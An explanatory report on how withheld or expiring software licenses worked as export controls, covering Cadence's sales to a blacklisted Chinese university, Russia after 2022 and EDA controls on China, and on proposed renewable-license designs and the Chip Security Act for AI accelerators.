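Customers with expiring licenses have to come back to the vendor, which gives it regular chances to check who they are. But the vendor also has a commercial reason not to check too carefully. In 2016, a Cadence vice president complained that the company was losing business by withholding hardware from this customer over a late payment. The executive also described the customer as the maker of China's TianHe supercomputers, which had put the university on the Entity List. Cadence went on to make over $43 million in further sales to the customer.

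Cadence's American lawyers noticed the warning signs in September 2020 and stopped sales to the customer. Two months later, an employee asked what to do about a hardware loan that was about to expire. A sales director replied that taking the equipment back would be very difficult without a replacement, because the customer was using it. A vice president added, "Our first priority is to keep them happy."

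Cadence then transferred the customer's software and chip designs to Phytium, which shared some staff with the customer. One employee described the two companies as "the same customer." An engineering director explained that transferring the chip designs meant moving records in Cadence's system from one name to the other and replacing the contacts. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, about a week before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List too.

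Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls and paid over $140 million in total, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This was more than three times the value of the 56 transactions, which gives other vendors a strong reason to check their customers more carefully. But Cadence paid in 2025, almost five years after the last transaction.

### Russia after February 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Autodesk and other Western makers of engineering software suspended their business in Russia. When a vendor leaves a country, what its customers lose depends on the kind of license they have:

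| What the customer has | When the program stops |
|---|---|
| A permanent license file on its own server | Possibly never, but a replacement server needs a new file from the vendor |
| A permanent license on a dongle | When the dongle breaks or gets lost |
| A license file with an expiry date | On that date |
| A program that requires an online sign-in | As soon as the vendor closes the account |

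A firm that had bought permanent licenses years earlier could therefore keep using its software, while one that had moved to the newest online subscriptions might lose access at once. Neither would get updates or support, and the firm with permanent licenses would have a growing problem as its servers aged and needed replacing.

Russian officials soon considered letting people use foreign software without permission. *Russia to Legalize Software Piracy* (Mitchell, 2022) translates a report in the newspaper Kommersant about a plan circulating among government agencies. One part would have created compulsory licenses for software under article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code, which lets the government authorize the use of inventions and industrial designs in an emergency without the patent holder's consent. Another would have suspended criminal and administrative penalties.

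Russia's industry ministry made a similar proposal, limited to software from countries that supported the sanctions, according to Interfax's *Russian state customers may obtain right to use unlicensed software*. The ministry wanted other agencies to draft the necessary changes to the criminal and administrative codes.

Russia's own software industry opposed the idea. It wrote to the government that its products would struggle to compete with familiar foreign programs that had become "free," according to an article on Mondaq (2022) by the Russian law firm Gorodissky & Partners. By March 11, less than a week after Mitchell's post, the digital development ministry had said that no such law was planned. The firm concluded that foreign software makers still had the same legal protection as Russian ones.

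Russia passed a law on March 8 that let the government exempt listed goods or groups of goods from some intellectual property rules, according to DLA Piper (2022). This power is not the general permission to use unlicensed software that the industry ministry had asked for.

Even if the proposal had become law, it wouldn't have made an expired program start. A compulsory license gives the user legal permission, but only the vendor can sign a genuine key. Russian firms would still have needed cracked copies or forged keys. The law would mainly have removed the risk of prosecution at home for using them.

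### Buying through someone else

A company that a vendor refuses to supply can also try to get genuine keys through an intermediary. In *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, Richardson and Aarne, two researchers who work on AI and hardware policy, consider how Huawei might have used American EDA tools to design advanced chips in 2023, years after it went on the Entity List. They think shell companies are the most likely route, ahead of cracking the software. Someone can set up a shell company in days, while the authorities may take years to shut it down.

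The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Richardson and Aarne cite press reports that Huawei tried and failed to share licenses through a joint project with the European chip maker STMicroelectronics. They also mention a rumor that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before new controls began. If the rumor is true, long-lasting keys would have been enough for Huawei to keep using the software after that.

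An intermediary defeats the license check the same way the university's false name did. The vendor signs a real key for an approved customer, but the hostid in it can belong to a machine anywhere. Richardson and Aarne suggest moving EDA tools to the cloud, where the provider could watch for suspicious use. But an industry expert told them that determined customers could still use false documents and VPNs to hide, and that vendors would also need to inspect sites in person.

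### What decided the effect of withheld keys

The episodes differed in how soon the keys would run out and in what customers could use in their place:

| | Chinese chip designers in 2025 | Mikron, Huawei and SMIC | Russian firms since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left on existing keys | Up to a year at Synopsys | Unknown | Anywhere from none to unlimited |
| Dependence on the vendor's servers | For downloads, fixes and support | For downloads, which stayed open, and new keys | For online products, and for updates to the rest |
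| Cracked copies | Less useful for advanced chips | Could have used the downloaded software | Useful where an old version is good enough |
| Domestic substitutes | Growing, but behind on the newest chips | The same for Huawei and SMIC | Local makers feared losing sales to unlicensed copies |

Cracked EDA tools are less useful for advanced chips because a chip designer needs regularly updated files from the factory. These files, called a process design kit, describe what the factory can manufacture. Richardson and Aarne estimate from Chinese online posts that updates come about once a month. They say that the updates also check the customer's software license, so a company with an old cracked copy would find it hard to have its chip made at a factory such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

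This protection depends on the factory caring about piracy. It also doesn't stop people from using cracked tools for earlier stages of the work, and vendors have found counterfeit keys at several chip companies. Mechanical design often has no such link to a factory. A machine shop can make a bracket from a drawing made in a five-year-old program, so a cracked or permanent copy stays useful for much longer.

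The effect of withholding EDA software is hard to measure because the United States has usually restricted chips and manufacturing at the same time. Richardson and Aarne argue that analysts credited the EDA controls with damage that the hardware controls had done. The same problem affects Synopsys' revenue in China, which had been growing by about 25% a year but was already down 28% from a year earlier in the quarter before the May letter. Campbell blamed earlier limits on advanced chips, which had led customers to abandon projects, and said that Synopsys was still selling EDA software in China on recurring contracts.

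Chinese substitutes were gaining ground before the ban. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova (2025) say that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens's combined share of China's EDA market fell from about 90% to nearly 70% in around six years. Elsewhere in the report, they put the current share at over 80%, so the fall could be half as large. They argue that export controls are speeding up the shift to Chinese tools. They received funding from an EDA trade group and two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, whose members and customers have a lot to lose from tighter controls.

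The ban gave Chinese customers another reason to switch to Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware reports that they kept testing tools from the Chinese companies Empyrean and Xpeedic even after the American support sites reopened. An Empyrean executive said the company now aimed to join the top tier of EDA vendors (TechNode, 2025). Well after the ban ended, Synopsys' customers in China were reluctant to sign multiyear contracts, according to *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025*, an analysis from the research firm Futurum (Wang, 2025).

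Yearly keys gave these customers time to prepare. A company whose key had eight months left could finish a chip, test a Chinese tool and retrain its engineers before the key expired. The extra time helps most with older kinds of chip. Richardson and Aarne, writing before the ban, said that Empyrean's complete set of tools covered 28nm designs, which Cadence had supported for 13 years. A company designing at 3nm couldn't have replaced its American tools in eight months, and probably not in several years.

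## Renewable licenses for disconnected AI accelerators

Synopsys could cut off its customers in China just by waiting for their yearly keys to expire. But AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, normally keep working until they break, whoever has them. Offline licensing would require each chip to get a new signed license every few days or weeks to keep working.

### A design that needs only new firmware

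Two research groups, led by Aarne and by Kulp, first proposed the general idea. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described a simple version that a chip maker could introduce quickly, ideally by updating only the firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) of chips it had already sold.

Under this design, a regulator signs a license for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last about a week:

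10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

When the chip starts up, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the chip maker has signed the firmware, and doesn't start if the signature is wrong.
2. It looks in its memory for a license with a valid signature from the regulator. The license must name this chip and have a higher number than any license the chip has used before.
3. If there is no such license, the chip reports this and refuses to do any computing.
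4. If there is one, the chip records the license's number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

The owner can store several licenses on the chip in advance, so that the chip doesn't have to stop when one runs out. At a site with no internet connection, the owner collects the chips' ID numbers, sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and carries the signed licenses back in.

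This requires a chip that rejects altered firmware and older signed versions that don't check for licenses, and that has some memory the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public description of its H100 chip implies that it has both features, but doesn't include how much of that memory is free.

The amount of use each license allows matters because one way to record a used license is to permanently burn a tiny fuse on the chip. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each license takes one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses needs licenses that last at least 18 days to work for five years. With 30 fuses, each license must last two months. A shortage of fuses could force the regulator to accept a long delay before a revocation takes effect.

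The design is weakest against people who can open the chip and, for instance, interfere with the signals that count its cycles. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. If a technician needed eight hours per chip, unlocking 10,000 would take one person about 40 working years. A leaked signing key is much more dangerous, because one key can produce licenses for every chip. A flaw in a firmware release is also much more dangerous, because owners who never install the corrected version can keep exploiting it.

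### A design with thousands of checks in the circuits

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger design that requires new chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would check licenses independently:

1. When the chip powers on, every block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
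3. The issuer signs a license for each number and sends the licenses back.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built into its wiring, and raises its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for every operation it permits. At zero, it blocks the part of the chip's work that it controls.

Nobody can use a license twice, because each one fits only a single random number.

The blocks also do small jobs that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. This is like moving part of a program's calculation into a dongle. Cutting out the license check risks breaking the chip, and an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

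The main drawback is that chips take years to design and manufacture, and new ones take longer still to replace those already in use. A key built into the wiring also can't be changed, so if someone steals the matching private key, the chips that rely on it lose their protection for good. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case one has a flaw or someone breaks the cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each license has to reveal 50 of them. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, up to half the secret would be exposed, but an attacker making one guess a second would still need about a year to forge a license.

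In the main version of the design, the issuer also can't tell which chip a random number came from, because the blocks have no secret key with which to sign it. The owner of 10,000 approved chips could switch off 1,000 of them and send in numbers from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. The issuer would limit how many chips run, as with a floating license, but not which ones. To prevent this, each chip would need to prove its identity separately.

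### How the parts compare with engineering software

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide chip licensing into three parts: the license, a meter that measures use, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when the license runs out. The precedents they give are Secure Boot, which stops a computer from starting with unapproved firmware, and Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra functions on Intel's chips. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions the limits that Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. None of these is a license server or a borrowed license, so the comparison in this table isn't the researchers' own:

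| Task | Engineering software | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Staying authorized | A heartbeat to the server, every two minutes by default in FlexNet | A prepaid allowance, with no contact until it runs low |
| Limiting time offline | The borrowing period, often up to 30 days | The total size of the licenses on the chip |
| Identifying the machine | A hostid, usually reported by software that the customer controls | An ID in protected memory, plus a private key for signing reports (2024 design) |
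| Measuring use | The laptop's clock | A count of cycles or operations |
| Counting copies | A server keeps one tally for the whole network | Each chip tracks only its own allowance |
| Enforcing a refusal | Code inside the program | Firmware (2024) or circuits (2025) |

A prepaid license suits a disconnected chip much better than a heartbeat, but as with a borrowed license, the issuer can't recall it. Renewal is easier for the chip's owner than for an engineer who has borrowed a license, because the owner can add licenses while the old ones are still running. FlexNet doesn't let a borrower extend a loan until it ends.

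The cycle counter has to be harder to tamper with than the laptop's clock, because the owner gains from every cycle it fails to count. Petrie suggests comparing the readings of several meters. If the readings disagreed, the chip would discard the rest of its allowance, which would punish an honest owner whose meter had failed.

### The trade-off between outages and diverted chips

The issuer has to decide how much running time a chip may hold at once. If the owner tops up each chip to L days of licenses every R days, and the chip runs constantly, it has L days left just after a top-up and L − R days just before the next one.

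If the issuer's systems fail just before a top-up, which is the worst time, the chip has L − R days left, so it can keep running through any outage shorter than that. A thief or smuggler gains the most by diverting the chip just after a top-up, when it can run for another L days.

With L = 30 and R = 7, the chip keeps running through any outage shorter than 23 days, and a diverted chip can run for up to 30 days. A chip diverted at a random time has an average of 26.5 days left on its license.

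These two numbers rise and fall together. A chip can survive an outage of X days only if L is greater than X + R. The revocation delay is therefore always longer than the outages the chip can survive, and only more frequent top-ups can narrow the gap.

The License Center at MathWorks was completely down for ten days after the 2025 ransomware attack. An outage of that length at a chip-license issuer would have these effects:

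| L (days) | R (days) | Survives outages shorter than | Diverted chip runs for up to | Effect of a 10-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 23 days | 30 days | No chips stop |
| 14 | 1 | 13 days | 14 days | No chips stop |
| 14 | 7 | 7 days | 14 days | 43% stop, for up to 3 days |
| 7 | 1 | 6 days | 7 days | All stop, for 3 to 4 days |
| 7 | 7 | None | 7 days | All stop, for 3 to 10 days |

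The 43% figure is based on the owner spreading top-ups evenly over the week. The chips then have between 7 and 14 days left when the outage starts, and the three-sevenths with less than ten days left run out.

With L = 14, daily top-ups nearly double the longest outage a chip can survive, from 7 days to 13, without giving a diverted chip any extra time. They are easy to automate on a connected site, but on a disconnected site someone would have to carry files in every day, so disconnected sites will probably need a larger L.

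Carrying files also adds to the revocation delay. If a license takes two days to reach the site and the issuer decides to stop renewing just after signing one, the chip still gets that last renewal two days later and can run until day 32.

Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licenses that last for days, to give owners time to restore communication by satellite or by carrying storage devices. This helps when the network fails, but not when the issuer can't sign licenses. If licenses lasted only a few days, an outage like the one at MathWorks would stop every chip.

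The limit of L days also starts only when the issuer stops renewing, which may be long after the diversion. Until then, the new owner can keep getting licenses through whoever had approval for the chip. The 2024 paper suggests random inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licenses for any missing chips. If inspectors took 90 days to notice that a chip was gone, it could run for up to 120 days in all.

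### Licenses that count use instead of days

Both of Petrie's designs limit use but set no expiry date. A chip that works half the time takes 60 days to use up a 30-day allowance. With weekly top-ups, it could keep working through an outage of up to 53 days instead of 23. But a smuggler can also make the allowance last longer by running the chip less, so L no longer sets a date by which a diverted chip must stop.

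Idle chips can build up a large reserve of licenses if the issuer isn't careful. Suppose it sends every chip seven days' worth of licenses each week, and one chip runs only half the time. That chip saves three and a half days' worth a week, and after a year it could run for another 182 days without new licenses.

To prevent this, before issuing more licenses, the regulator could demand a report, signed by the chip, showing that it has used its old ones. The regulator would then know how much to add to bring the chip up to L.

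In the firmware design, a chip that is switched off loses whatever remains of the license it is using but keeps the ones it hasn't started. If a thief unplugs a chip that holds four full licenses of 7.7 days, one of them in use, the other three still allow 23 days of work. In the 2025 design, the chip loses everything when it is switched off, because each block starts again from zero with a new random number.

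A thief normally has to unplug a chip to move it. With the 2025 design, a stolen chip would then need a new license to run at all, whatever the value of L. This also burdens honest owners, because the margin of L − R days lasts only while the power stays on. If a data center with a 23-day margin loses power for a minute during an outage at the issuer, its chips stay off until the issuer recovers. At a disconnected site, every restart requires carrying files out and back before the chips can work again.

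The firmware design handles restarts better, provided the owner has spare licenses on the chip. Smaller licenses would waste less at each restart, but they would use up the fuses faster.

### Stopping a chip or slowing it down

O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a chip without a license should shut down or keep working at reduced capacity. Engineering software vendors have made both choices.

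Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would let honest owners save their work and keep a few essential services running through an outage. But a diverted chip could then run slowly forever. If unlicensed chips kept 10% of their speed, a smuggler with 10,000 of them would have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones.

A chip could also restrict only one kind of work. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so a limit on data transfers between chips would obstruct training while leaving each chip useful for smaller jobs. The issuer would have to be confident that nobody could do anything dangerous with chips working separately.

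A short grace period at full speed, with a warning, would let owners save their work before the chips stop completely. An hour of grace would add little to the revocation delay of a 30-day license. The warning matters more for AI chips than for most engineering programs, because a training run may use thousands of chips, and the first license to expire could stop them all.

### Who signs, and who can refuse

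A single issuer is a single point of failure, both for outages and for theft of the signing key. Petrie suggests having several regulators, each with its own key, and requiring some fraction of them to sign every license. With three signers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed | Signers that must fail, or refuse, to stop renewals | Keys a thief needs to forge a license |
|---|---|---|
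| One of three | Three | One |
| Two of three | Two | Two |
| Three of three | One | Three |

Requiring two of three signers is the compromise, as with a triad of license servers. One signer could be down for ten days without stopping any chips, as long as the other two didn't depend on the same systems. The issuers could then choose a smaller L, because they would need less margin for outages. No single signer could cut off a chip or keep it running.

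Petrie's 2025 paper also considers what would happen if someone destroyed all the signing keys, which would permanently disable every chip that relied on them. The remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded.

Neither of Petrie's papers settles who should decide on renewals. The 2024 paper argues that chip makers probably shouldn't, since refusing a customer could be bad publicity for them. Cadence's sales to a blacklisted university, under another name, suggest that lost revenue would deter chip makers from refusing at least as much. Petrie would still let chip makers distribute licenses that a regulator has approved, because they already have the servers.

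A government has different reasons to refuse renewal, and some may have nothing to do with how the customer uses the chips. The 40-day ban on EDA sales to China, for example, was apparently part of a trade dispute. If a government blocked license renewals for 40 days, AI chips in constant use with L = 30 and R = 7 would all stop after 23 to 30 days and stay off for the remaining 10 to 17.

Foreign buyers might accept this more easily if their own government were one of the signers. The 2025 paper mentions countries in an international agreement as possible issuers, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest research on systems that let several parties issue licenses together. If the buyer's country were one of three signers and each license needed approval from two, it could keep its chips running with the support of one other country.

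### Objections from chip makers and buyers

Buyers who keep their data centers off the internet do so to stop information from getting out, but the 2025 design requires them to send files out regularly. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips, and acknowledges that this may worry owners. It would be hard to reassure them, because the files consist of random numbers, which look the same as encrypted secrets. The firmware design largely avoids this problem, because once the regulator has the chips' ID numbers, licenses only need to travel inward, unless the regulator also wants signed reports on how the chips have used their licenses.

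Another objection is that a fault in the licensing circuits could stop legitimate chips from running. Petrie replies that chip designers already know how to test the many other ready-made circuits they put into chips. But a fault in the licensing circuits could let an outsider switch off a data center, which a fault in an ordinary circuit usually wouldn't. Petrie's security goals do cover this danger, requiring that the circuits not let anyone shut down legitimate chips, steal data from them or alter their calculations.

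Owners may also dislike telling a regulator who they are, where their chips are and what they use them for. The 2024 paper treats these details as optional parts of a license application. It argues that occasional, mostly automated requests would bother owners less than letting a regulator monitor and control their chips remotely. It also argues that large companies, which own most AI chips, can handle the paperwork. A university with a few dozen chips might find the paperwork more of a burden.

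Chip makers risk losing customers who prefer a chip nobody can switch off. Petrie counters that licensing might let chip makers sell to customers that export controls now rule out. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments would need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want other safeguards. They see a more realistic benefit, which is that governments might not extend the controls to more countries.

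The chip industry has publicly questioned whether even tracking chips, a milder measure than licensing, is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Even if Foster's account is right, it doesn't show that licensing would work, because a chip that can report its location doesn't necessarily have a secure way to disable itself.

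### What the Chip Security Act requires

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. The bill deals with where chips are, not whether they may run.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could take several forms:

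- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a US company, or another trusted one, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks over a network
- any other method that the department finds reliable enough

In a network location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A disconnected chip can't reply, so its owner would have to rely on inspections or statements to show where it is.

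Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls the inspections "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner might have time to move the evidence. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the deadlines far too long.

Huizenga's text doesn't require operating licenses. It states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require features that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." If a check fails, companies might have to report the failure to the department, but the chip would keep running.

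The wording doesn't forbid such features either, and it leaves the department's other powers in place. Within two years, the department would also have to study stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and that study could cover offline licensing. If chips had good enough security mechanisms, the department could recommend more flexible export rules, the bargain Petrie hopes will attract chip makers. It could also waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies competing with foreign ones and several other conditions were met.

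In July, Beijing protested a move to add three export-control measures to the defense bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support in Congress grew in November after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

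Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to include in the defense bill. As of December 5, 2026, the act wasn't yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defense bill, and its wording on chip security could differ from Huizenga's.
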